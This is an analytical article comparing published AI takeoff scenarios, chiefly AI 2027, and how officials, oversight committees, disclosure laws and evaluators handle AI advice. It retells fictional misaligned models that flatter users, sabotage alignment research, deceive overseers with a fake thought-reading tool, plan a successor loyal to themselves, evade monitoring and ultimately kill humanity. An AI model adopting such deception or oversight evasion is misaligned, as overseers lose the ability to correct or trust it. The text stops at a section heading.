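# Government decision-making with AI advisors in published AI takeoff scenarios

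## The scenarios compared and the ideas they share

An AI takeoff scenario is a dated, step-by-step story of how artificial intelligence might go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers, strategists and government offices have published several since 2023, along with essays that argue about the same events without narrating them. Many of these works are as much about governments as about technology, with presidents reading briefings, committees voting and diplomats bargaining, often with an AI advisor available. An AI advisor here is any AI system that officials consult for analysis, forecasts, options or negotiating advice.

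*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the best-known of these stories, follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, as AI takes over AI research. In October 2027, a committee of OpenBrain's leaders and American officials must vote on whether to keep using a model that may be working against them. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending.

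### Why people write them

Kokotajlo and colleagues compare predicting superhuman AI in 2027 to predicting the course of a third world war. They think it is still worth trying because, as when the US military games out a war over Taiwan, working through a full scenario turns up questions that nobody had thought to ask. Concrete dates also let people check later who was right.

*AI 2040: Plan A* (Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a second scenario from the AI Futures Project, adds another use for scenarios, which Larsen and colleagues call "scenario scrutiny". It involves trying to write a detailed and plausible story in which a policy proposal succeeds, and seeing where the story gets stuck. They think most AI policy proposals would fail this test, and that few people run it because it exposes the faults in their own favorite ideas.

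*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), describes five futures that government departments can use to test their policies. It does not estimate how likely each one is.

A reader needs to know a scenario's purpose before treating it as evidence of how governments behave. *AI 2027* is predictive, so its officials do roughly what its authors expected officials to do. *AI 2040* is prescriptive. Its American and Chinese governments strike a deal because its authors want them to, and the AI Futures Project describes the scenario as what should happen, not what will. Larsen and colleagues also predict what would follow the deal, so the later part of the story is a conditional forecast, an estimate of what will happen if a given policy or event occurs. The British scenarios deliberately leave out any intervention by the UK government so that policymakers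 can supply their own. If ministers seem passive in them, this reflects the design and isn't evidence of how ministers would act.

### Basic terms

**Takeoff** is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, this takes nine months. It starts in March 2027, when an AI can do the job of an AI company's best programmer faster and more cheaply, and reaches superintelligence by December.

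**Superintelligence** is AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, was superhuman at Go but not superintelligent, because it could do nothing else. A superintelligence would also have to negotiate better than the best diplomat and plan better than the best general. Several of the works use AGI (artificial general intelligence) for the earlier stage at which AI matches skilled people across most mental work.

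The **Spec**, short for model specification, is the document that defines how a company's AI should behave and whom it should obey. The Spec for Agent-1, an early OpenBrain model, has a few vague goals, such as assisting the user and not breaking the law, and a long list of specific dos and don'ts. OpenBrain can train a model on this document but can't inspect the model's internals to check that the training worked, so its staff have to judge from the behavior they have seen so far.

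An AI is **aligned** if it has taken on the goals and rules its developers intended, and **misaligned** if it has not. OpenBrain's Agent-3 is misaligned. It flatters its users, covers up failures and sometimes uses statistical tricks to make dull experimental results look exciting. These incidents become rarer as training goes on, but the researchers cannot tell whether the model has become more honest or has got better at lying. Its successor, Agent-4, is "adversarially" misaligned, meaning that it knowingly works against the company while appearing to serve it. An official taking advice from Agent-4 would risk being deliberately undermined, not just flattered.

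The **AI R&D progress multiplier** is how many times faster algorithmic progress goes with AI doing research than with humans alone. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier takes into account the time spent waiting for experiments to run. But it covers only better algorithms, which Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which grows at its normal rate, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

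The multiplier is also relative to the speed of human researchers, which makes large values easy to misread. If the cost of training a model like GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 system, halves every year with human researchers, a multiplier of 100 would make it halve every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have run out of improvements after five to ten years, the AI researchers would run out after 18 to 37 days.

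### The works compared

The earliest of the essays is Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series from June 2024. He calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expects automated researchers to compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He calls this claim descriptive, but he spends much of the chapter arguing that such a project is the only sane option, so it is hard to separate what he expects the government to do from what he wants it to do.

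*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is a strategy paper with no storyline. It proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that tries to gain sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project by cyberattack or, in extreme cases, by striking its datacenters. In *AI 2040*, the governments deliberately enter a related regime of "mutually assured compute destruction".

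In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research group Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in under ten years. They argue that people can't focus on alignment alone and leave every other problem to an aligned superintelligence, because some hard decisions would come up before such a system existed, and some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. The preparations they suggest include building and testing AI tools for collective decision-making now, so that these are in wide use by the time progress speeds up.

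The two foresight projects cover a wider range, including futures with no takeoff. GO-Science built its first set of scenarios for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* warned that the quick work might have missed evidence or perspectives. GO-Science took five large uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which produced 32 combinations. It tested these for coherence, which left 13, and experts voted for the final five. The June 2026 revision makes job losses a separate, sixth uncertainty. Only the last of its five scenarios, Take-Off, has AI outperforming human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030. In that scenario, misaligned systems pose severe risks and the AI race takes priority over safety.

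The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, did similar work between August 2024 and April 2025. Its *The future of AI* has five scenarios with two endings each, sorted by whether automated research makes progress fast and whether one actor dominates. CFG combined the answers to nine yes-or-no questions about the world and dropped combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It dropped an AI arms race without automated AI research because it thought governments would probably not treat AI as a top security priority until research sped up. A guess about governments therefore helped determine which scenarios CFG wrote.

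| Work and date | Authors | Kind | Assumed pace | Who makes the decisive choice | What AI advisors do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*, June 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Forecast, with advocacy | AGI by 2027, then a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less | The US government, through a national project | AI strengthens defenses; hard calls fall to a government chain of command |
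| *Superintelligence Strategy*, March 2025 | Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang | Recommendation | No dated timeline | Rival states able to sabotage one another | No part in the deterrence argument |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, March 2025 | William MacAskill, Fin Moorhouse | Argument and recommendation | A century of technological progress in under a decade | Politicians and heads of AI companies | Might help significantly, but people and institutions still limit the speed of decisions |
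| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Scott Alexander | Forecast | Nine months from superhuman programmer to superintelligence | The Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials | Advise OpenBrain, then officials: deceptively in the race ending, loyally in the slowdown ending |
| *The future of AI*, 2025 | Centre for Future Generations | Foresight | Anything from a plateau to an intelligence explosion | Varies; in one ending, a few firms that governments cannot challenge | Varies with how capable AI agents become |
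| *AI 2040*, July 2026 | Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt, Daniel Kokotajlo | Recommendation, with conditional forecasts | Superintelligence in 2040; in 2030 without the deal | The US and Chinese governments, in a 2029 deal | Serve many people, not one small group |
| *AI Scenarios 2030*, June 2026 (first set 2023) | UK Government Office for Science | Foresight | Progress slows, continues or takes off by 2030 | Left open, for policymakers to fill in | Varies; how much autonomy people grant AI is one of the uncertainties |

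The takeoffs in these works happen in much the same way. AI becomes good enough to do AI research, which speeds up the research and produces better AI that speeds it up further, while the people in charge keep reading, meeting and deciding at about their old rate. How the scenario ends depends heavily on two assumptions: how far officials can and will act on their own judgement (the agency assumption), and how much AI changes while they deliberate (the speed assumption). Aschenbrenner assumes very fast AI progress and a government that responds late but then with enormous force, as it did over Covid. The officials in *AI 2027* face a similar speed and mostly react, deferring to their advisors and adding security requirements to contracts. In *AI 2040*, governments have enough agency to change the speed of AI progress.

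The seven works are not independent, so their agreement about the mechanism is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Four people worked on both *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*. CFG exchanged informal feedback with the *AI 2027* team while writing its own scenarios. Kokotajlo's 2021 blog post "What 2026 Looks Like", a single story with dates covering the next five years of AI, is the direct predecessor of *AI 2027*, and CFG also lists it as a model for its scenarios.

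### The writing of AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their scenario in chronological order, period by period, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They drew on extrapolated trends, experience at OpenAI (where Kokotajlo had been a researcher), feedback from more than 100 people, and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people role-play governments, companies and AIs. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the result in a livelier style.

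According to AI 2027, the race ending was written first, with no particular ending in mind, because it seemed the most plausible. The slowdown ending was written afterwards, through several versions, to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. The race ending is therefore what the authors expected to happen, while the slowdown ending describes how humans would be most likely to stay in control given the situation of October 2027. It does not claim that officials would probably behave that way.

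The authors recommend neither ending. They think slowing down is a better choice than racing, but they reject many of the other choices in both branches. They published their own recommendations fifteen months later in *AI 2040*.

AI 2027 is less certain about its dates than its title suggests. Its forecast through 2026 mostly extends existing trends, and it treats everything after that as much less certain, because by then AI is speeding up its own development. In April 2025, its team thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later; Lifland's median for the superhuman programmer was 2030. They also thought the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to about five times slower or faster. At the slow end, a government would face five years of crisis meetings instead of one.

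### From Agent-1 to Agent-4

OpenBrain trains Agent-1 in late 2025, and by early 2026 it gives the company a progress multiplier of 1.5, although it is still bad at long tasks and needs careful management. Agent-2 follows in January 2027 and triples the pace. It is almost as good as the top human experts at building and running experiments, but only as good as a lower-ranking OpenBrain scientist at deciding which ones to run. China steals a copy in February. Agent-3, the superhuman programmer, arrives in March. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but the multiplier rises only to 4 because research has bottlenecks other than coding. The multiplier reaches 10 in June, when most of the company's human researchers can no longer usefully contribute, and 25 in August, when DeepCent has a multiplier of 10. In July, OpenBrain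 releases a cheaper version, Agent-3-mini, to the public and announces that it has achieved AGI. Agent-4 arrives in September. A single copy is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies run at about 50 times human thinking speed. OpenBrain now makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, and DeepCent is two months behind.

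## What officials know and who tells them

In *AI 2027*, very few American officials know about OpenBrain's models while the company is building them. In January 2027, only 50 know what Agent-2 can do: 15 in the White House, 10 each at the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and 5 at the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body. About 200 OpenBrain employees also know, and several people on the project are spying for China.

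OpenBrain voluntarily presents Agent-2 to national security officials in February, because only the executive branch could still stop the company and because officials might find out anyway and resent the secrecy. Since the briefing is voluntary, OpenBrain also decides what goes into it. The officials are most interested in Agent-2's hacking ability, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. A staffer sets out options up to nationalizing OpenBrain, but the President defers to advisors from the tech industry and only adds security requirements to the company's defense contract.

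### The President's question

By May, the President and his advisors have seen an early version of Agent-3. They agree that AGI is probably imminent but disagree about what it will mean, and for now they focus on security. Within two months, everyone who works on OpenBrain's models must have a security clearance. The company sidelines or fires some non-Americans, people with suspect political views, and AI safety sympathizers. It fears the sympathizers might become whistleblowers, and they are among the people most likely to tell the government if something goes wrong.

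In August, the pace of AI progress alarms the White House. Defense officials wonder whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, or whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent defenseless. The President, used to people who flatter him and later betray him, worries that the AIs might be doing the same. He asks whether they are entirely on America's side and whether the military can safely build them into its command systems. OpenBrain replies that it has tested its systems extensively and that they are fully obedient.

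OpenBrain's evidence that Agent-3 is aligned is much weaker than its assurances to the President suggest. In April, its researchers could not tell whether Agent-3 had absorbed the Spec or was only following it for now. The safety team had also built deliberately misaligned models to test its methods, and the worst of them behaved well in training and badly afterwards. OpenBrain may not be lying to the President, since most insiders believe that Agent-3 is aligned, but he hears their conclusion without the evidence against it. The five officials from the AI Safety Institute could in principle have given him a second opinion, but nobody in the story asks them for one.

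The White House is therefore fairly well informed about what the AI can do, but it has no independent source on whether to trust the AI.

### Who is left out

Congress knows much less. *AI 2027* says in a footnote that Congress and the courts can't stop OpenBrain because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed. The public sees only released products. Outside evaluators get Agent-3-mini a week before its release in July and find that, with some extra training on public data, it can guide amateurs through designing a bioweapon. The scenario gives no sign that the evaluators ever get to test the full Agent-3.

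America's allies are in a similar position. OpenBrain had promised to share its models with the UK's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as external release, so the promise doesn't cover models used only inside the company. In August, the White House gives its Five Eyes intelligence partners some useful information and limited access to Agent-3, to build goodwill in case of a conflict with China. By October, Agent-4 has made this access out of date, and the allies are outraged when they find out.

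Britain did lose access to American models in 2026, but for a different reason than in the scenario. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the British institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that the Trump administration had asked developers not to share new models with the institute before release, and had dropped the request by October. The scenario was right that an ally's access is fragile, although here the US government was the obstacle, and only briefly. The restored access is to models "before release", so it might not cover a model that a company plans to keep for itself.

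### OpenBrain's head start in AI advice

From June, OpenBrain increasingly uses Agent-3 for its own strategic decisions, including how to allocate resources and how to manage its relationship with the government. This gives it another advantage over the officials who are supposed to oversee it. They have nothing comparable until December, about six months later, when Cabinet members and senior lawmakers can first talk directly to OpenBrain's best model. Before then, the military has tried out older models for data analysis and surveillance, and anyone can use Agent-3-mini from July.

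Agent-3 is a useful advisor but not a brilliant one. OpenBrain's staff are skeptical at first but come to rely on it as it builds a good record on short-term decisions, where they can soon see whether its advice worked. It is less useful where results are hard to judge, because it tends to say what people want to hear. On politics, it repeats the median view of news sources and educated elites unless it knows the user disagrees, in which case it agrees with the user. When asked about the AI race, it mentions "serious theoretical concerns" but adds that current methods seem to be working well, which is roughly what the company already thinks.

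If an executive asked Agent-3 whether OpenBrain could honestly reassure the President, it would probably repeat the executive's own opinion with better arguments. Its good record on short-term choices is weak evidence of its judgement on a question like that. Agent-3 also isn't yet a superhuman strategist, so the company's head start in the summer of 2027 probably matters more for the speed and low cost of the advice than for its quality.

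### The August plans

Officials draw up four sets of contingency plans in August, and each depends on information that they may not have.

If America's lead is in danger, the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the datacenters of rival American companies and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%, compared with DeepCent's 10%. Officials would need good intelligence on how close DeepCent is. They would also need to know that OpenBrain and its AI could safely be trusted with that much more power, but their only source for this is OpenBrain itself.

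The Pentagon also plans strikes on Chinese datacenters, which would require knowing where China's computing power is and how much would survive. One site at the Tianwan nuclear plant holds 60% of China's computing power, and DeepCent uses another 15% elsewhere, so destroying Tianwan would still leave DeepCent with about a fifth of its capacity.

A much smaller group plans for an AI going rogue, which most officials consider unlikely. The intelligence agencies mainly fear that an AI might escape and ally with a foreign adversary. The government and OpenBrain agree on an emergency shutdown system for any datacenter where someone detects suspicious activity. This system is meant for an escape, but Agent-4 has no reason to escape, because it can stay where it is, appear loyal and design a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. By September, it also runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity. Only the company's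 researchers see the odd test results that signal trouble, and officials have no arrangement for getting them.

Diplomats consider an arms control treaty with China. Large datacenters are hard to hide, and nuclear treaties offer a starting point, but the two countries would need a way to monitor each other's AI work. They also discuss whether both sides could halt research if someone found evidence of a rogue AI, which would require each government to believe the other's evidence. Most officials prefer to extend America's lead, and China's approaches to American diplomats produce no agreement.

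### How the rest of government finds out

In September, Agent-3 notices that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to it, as if Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover when it has no reason to. The alignment researchers circulate an internal memo, and the safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4 until the team knows more. Leadership is interested but hesitates, because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

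Nobody in the story has a duty to send this memo to the government, and no scene shows anyone doing so. In October, a whistleblower leaks it to the *New York Times*. Congress subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AGI and demand a pause. The White House, already nervous about the pace of progress and OpenBrain's power, puts officials on a joint Oversight Committee, where they hear the researchers' case. Without the leak, officials might have gone on relying on OpenBrain's assurances from August.

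### What disclosure laws would change

Two state laws, *California SB 53* (2025) and New York's RAISE Act, require some of the reporting that is missing from the story. The RAISE Act, amended through the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws apply to large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that OpenBrain passes in 2025.

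Both laws have nearly the same loophole that leaves the British government uninformed. They require a developer to publish a safety report only when it "deploys" a model, which they define as making it available to a third party. OpenBrain would have to publish a report on Agent-3-mini in July 2027, but not on Agents 2, 3 or 4 while it used them only in-house.

Large developers must use a separate, confidential channel to send a state office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. State officials would therefore probably have heard something about OpenBrain's hidden models well before October. But the summaries would contain the company's own view of the risk, and through the summer OpenBrain thought its methods worked. The summaries would also go out of date quickly, because one sent in June would describe Agent-3, and OpenBrain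 would be running Agent-4 by the time it sent the next.

Safety incidents have shorter reporting deadlines. Under both laws, a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Agent-4's behavior fits this definition. California requires a report within 15 days and New York within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). At Agent-4's pace, 15 days is enough for about two years of algorithmic progress, and 72 hours for about five months.

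The wording of the reporting deadlines may matter more than their length. California's clock starts when the developer discovers an incident, and OpenBrain's leaders could say that they had discovered only ambiguous test results. Under New York's RAISE Act, the clock can also start when the developer learns enough to support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. After the September memo, OpenBrain would find it harder to deny having reached that point, though its lawyers could still argue that the probes often give false alarms. Neither law helps if the company notices nothing, which AI 2027 describes as very plausible with a model as capable as Agent-4.

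SB 53's whistleblower protection is the part of the law most likely to change the story, because it doesn't depend on OpenBrain's leaders admitting that anything is wrong. Employees who work on safety risks can report a serious danger to the state Attorney General or a federal authority, and the company may not retaliate. A worried OpenBrain researcher could have gone to either in September, instead of to a newspaper in October. But the protection covers only people who have disclosed something, and OpenBrain got rid of its safety sympathizers in May, before they could. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and a federal contract imposed the security clearances.

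Both laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. OpenBrain's assurance to the President might violate this ban, unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith. OpenBrain, which is worth $1 trillion, could be fined at most $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for a repeat violation in New York.

Even if OpenBrain complied fully, its reports would go to California's emergency services office and New York's financial regulator. Both can forward incident reports to the federal government, but neither has to. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and the public would get only anonymized annual summaries, which in New York begin in 2028, after the story's crucial year. Under these laws, some state officials, and perhaps federal ones, would learn what OpenBrain reported, but Congress, the public and the British government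 would still depend largely on someone choosing to tell them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could do more to answer the President's question, since they can look at the evidence themselves. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that testing a model just before its release is not enough, because some of the most severe risks can arise earlier, while a company is using the model internally. One of Apollo's examples is a misaligned model that tries to poison its successor, as Agent-4 plans to do. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the companies, with the same access as employees.

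AI companies have started to give outside evaluators access to their internal models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team was getting employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. In the scenario, a team like this at OpenBrain could have seen the inconclusive alignment results in April and the warning signs in September, and told the White House about them.

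But this access depends on the company's consent and the terms it agrees to. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older arrangement, in which they saw only Anthropic's internal report and Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, but a company in OpenBrain's position would have a strong reason to. A White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies agreed to audits and internal controls, is also voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

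Congress is already better informed than the legislators in the scenario, who first hear about Agent-4 from a newspaper. On September 30, 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to a Senate subcommittee about incidents involving AI agents. He said that policymakers need reliable information about how AI systems have actually behaved (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

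Even with better access, officials might not have been able to tell whether Agent-4 was on America's side. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. She adds that a model that scores well on an alignment test may simply have learned to game the test. She wants companies to publish the underlying evidence so that more people can examine it. Evaluators inside OpenBrain could have brought the September findings to officials weeks earlier, but the findings would have been just as ambiguous.

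## The oversight committee and its divided vote

The White House creates the Oversight Committee in October 2027 by expanding a contract, not through a law. OpenBrain has worked for the Defense Department since 2026 under this contract, an "other transaction" agreement, which is a flexible kind of contract that avoids most federal purchasing rules. The expansion sets up a joint management committee of company leaders and several government employees. *AI 2027* doesn't list the members, but the 6–4 vote implies that there are ten, unless someone abstained.

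The White House worries that Agent-4 is misaligned, that a private company is becoming too powerful, and that people are losing their jobs. An official who cares mainly about OpenBrain's power could support the committee and still want Agent-4 to keep running under tighter government control. The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's CEO with someone it trusts but drops the idea after intense employee protests, so the CEO still has a say in whether the company's best model is safe to use.

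### The case for stopping Agent-4

The worried researchers want OpenBrain to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They present September's warning signs from the probes and other tests, none of which proves that Agent-4 is scheming. They argue that OpenBrain probably couldn't detect scheming, judging by the experiments with deliberately misaligned models, and that there are now several hints of it. The whole project depends on Agent-4, so if they are right, continuing to trust it could lead to an AI takeover.

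Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive because both the probes and the tests often give false alarms. This objection is reasonable, since OpenBrain had already ignored its AI lie detectors for the same reason. The skeptics also think Agent-4 couldn't do much harm even if it were misaligned, because Agent-3 monitors it inside secure datacenters. This second argument is less convincing, since Agent-4 is much smarter than Agent-3 and runs the company's cybersecurity.

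Their main argument is that China's DeepCent is only two months behind, so a slowdown would cost America its lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. Both options seem extreme and unlikely.

The story partly supports this argument. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain loses its lead by December and regains it in February only because the government has given it most of its American rivals' computing power. But the skeptics are too quick to dismiss a treaty. China had already approached American diplomats in August, and in the race ending it offers "unprecedented concessions" in November in return for a pause.

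Experts made a similar argument about real companies, telling Fortune (2026) that no company can credibly slow down alone because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes preventing cheating on a slowdown deal with China by having both countries give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. It disputes the common view that such a deal would need futuristic technology. Negotiators would probably struggle to arrange that access in the few weeks the committee has, so the proposal is more useful to a government that starts early.

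The CEO pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise in which Agent-4 would get more safety training and better monitoring while OpenBrain continues at almost full speed. But the extra training might only teach Agent-4 to hide its scheming better, which would remove the evidence that could make the committee reconsider. This is roughly what happens in the race ending, where a few quick fixes eliminate the warning signs without solving the problem.

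### The vote

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4, and in 2030 the AI that eventually replaces Agent-5 kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, and humans stay in control. The two stories are identical up to this vote, so the outcome depends on how two members vote.

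The slowdown in *AI 2027* depends on more than the committee's vote. OpenBrain first locks the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. The company shuts Agent-4 down only after the researchers question isolated copies about its earlier research and catch them telling contradictory lies. If the researchers had found nothing, the members who wanted to race could have asked for another vote. *AI 2027* also describes the slowdown ending's assumptions about technical alignment as optimistic.

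A simple calculation, which isn't from the scenario, illustrates how sensitive such a vote is. Suppose ten members vote independently, each with the same chance, *p*, of voting to slow down. The chance that at least six vote to slow down is the sum of C(10, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*) for *k* from 6 to 10, where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of ten. The table gives the result and two variations.

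| Each member's chance of voting to slow down | Slowdown, if it needs six votes | Slowdown, if continuing needs six votes | Slowdown, if all ten follow one briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 17% | 37% | 40% |
| 50% | 38% | 62% | 50% |
| 60% | 63% | 83% | 60% |

Small changes in each member's opinion have a large effect on the outcome. If every member's chance of voting for a slowdown rises from 40% to 60%, the chance that the committee votes for one rises from 17% to 63%.

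The outcome also depends on the default after a 5–5 tie. The scenario doesn't specify one, but OpenBrain is already using Agent-4, so a tie would probably leave it running. If each member has a 40% chance of voting for a slowdown, requiring six votes to continue would raise the chance of a slowdown from 17% to 37%. Making every member ten percentage points more likely to vote for a slowdown would have about the same effect. The people who draft the committee's contract might therefore affect the result as much as the people who brief it.

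### One briefing for ten people

The members would not vote independently, because they all hear the same researchers and the same CEO. Suppose the briefing is equally likely to be alarming or reassuring, and each member votes to slow down 80% of the time after an alarming briefing and 20% of the time after a reassuring one. Each member's overall chance of voting to slow down is still 50%. But the committee now slows down 97% of the time after an alarming briefing and less than 1% of the time after a reassuring one, so whoever writes the briefing almost decides the vote.

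If every member always follows the briefing, the committee is in effect one person and every vote is 10–0. This can make a slowdown more or less likely, and for members at 40% it becomes more likely. The committee also loses the protection of having several people check the evidence separately. Someone who wants to mislead it need only corrupt one source instead of persuading six people. A single AI advisor would have the same effect, even if each member consulted it in private.

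The 6–4 split suggests that the members still have some independence in October, when they hear from two opposing camps of researchers. In the race ending, they have much less by November. Agent-5 ensures that no evidence appears that would make the committee stop. It builds a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts, which gives accurate results in every test case but falsely shows that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. The committee is jubilant and gives Agent-5 more autonomy.

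Real governments could also come to rely on a single source. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at CAISSI, an independent AI center in the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* announced that the company would offer tools, training and expertise to the bodies that oversee how governments use AI for national security. This could help overseers with few technical staff, but if several rely on one company's tools, they could all make the same mistake.

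### Rules for a larger committee

In November of the slowdown ending, the President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five leading American rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The rivals' leaders accept token payments and don't sue, and in return they join the project. The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President.

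Mixing executives and officials prevents either side from controlling the AI alone, but one side could still hold a majority. With ten officials and five executives, the President might control the majority, since he can dismiss most of the officials who sit with him. With the numbers reversed, the executives could outvote the government. Some executives also got their seats in exchange for cooperating, which doesn't guarantee good judgement, and nobody on the committee represents Congress or the public.

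The committee also takes control of the Spec. The old wording was vague but seemed to put the company's leaders at the top of the chain of command. Now the full committee must approve any change, and its formally approved orders take priority over those of individual leaders. Under the new Spec, AIs must also refuse to help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs. This rule is meant to stop an executive or the President from building a model with secret loyalties to one person.

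"Sign-off from the full Oversight Committee" could mean a unanimous vote or a majority. If the vote must be unanimous, a single member could block a power grab, but also the correction of a dangerous mistake. If a majority is enough, one faction could rewrite the Spec over the others' objections. The rule also depends on the AI being aligned. OpenBrain's November model, Safer-1, is still misaligned, although people can read its reasoning and notice any serious plotting. An aligned model doesn't arrive until January. The rule bans only *unapproved* changes, so it wouldn't protect outsiders if the committee approved something harmful to them.

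The last rule lets all members, their staff and their AI assistants read the logs of every member's conversations with the models. It is meant to prevent members from secretly using AI to plot against each other. By February, OpenBrain is running 400,000 copies of Safer-3 at 75 times human speed, so in practice the assistants will have to do most of the reading. If those assistants are copies of a misaligned model, the check fails when it is most needed. The logs also don't record conversations between people.

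The logging rule has another gap, which the scenario doesn't discuss. To protect privacy, the rule exempts consumer accounts. This seems harmless in November because consumers can't use the most powerful models, but in May 2028 OpenBrain releases a smaller, still superhuman version of Safer-4 to the public. Unless the committee changes the rule, a member could then get excellent political advice from an ordinary account without the others knowing. The committee would still have a better model, but the release comes six months before a presidential election.

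### AI advice in the 2028 election

The election tests the rules in March 2028, when the Vice President is running in the primaries and Safer-3 could be the best campaign advisor in the world. But the committee members don't all support the same candidate, and because the logs are shared, none of them can secretly use it for a campaign.

Some members say the government should be able to ask what policies people want, since this helps the public as well as the government's chances of re-election. Others point out that the same argument applies to the other candidates, who should therefore get the same access. The committee eventually gives both major parties equal access. Some members agree out of idealism, but there is also an implicit threat of whistleblowing. The members expect that Congress, the courts and the public would react badly to a committee that decided who won the election.

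By September, the opposition candidate has few backers on the committee, where the President sits alongside a number of his own allies. Enough members still vote to keep the election fair. Both candidates have the same access to the AI for writing speeches, and any advice the President gets on handling a crisis is also available to his opponents, which makes it harder for him to take credit for the ideas. The Vice President, who was trailing badly in March, is now five points ahead and wins easily in November.

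The deal gives only the two major parties access to AI advice. Their access is equal, but the incumbent government has an advantage because it can act on the advice, while its opponents can only talk about it. For example, the administration's peace treaty with China, which the AIs negotiated, raises the Vice President's poll numbers.

The public model's release in May is a more serious problem. OpenBrain secretly instructs the model to improve public opinion of AI. AI is the biggest issue of the campaign, so a persuasive model with these instructions would probably help the party that had promoted AI. The committee could honestly claim to have treated both campaigns alike even while the same AI was influencing voters.

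The agreement also depends on the members disagreeing with each other, because if they all wanted the same candidate to win, none would object to what they could read in the logs. Voters can't check either. When they ask who controls the AIs, the Vice President vaguely describes a group of national security experts and technocrats. His opponent wants Congress to be in charge, and he replies that it would be too slow.

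### Whether the committee gives up power

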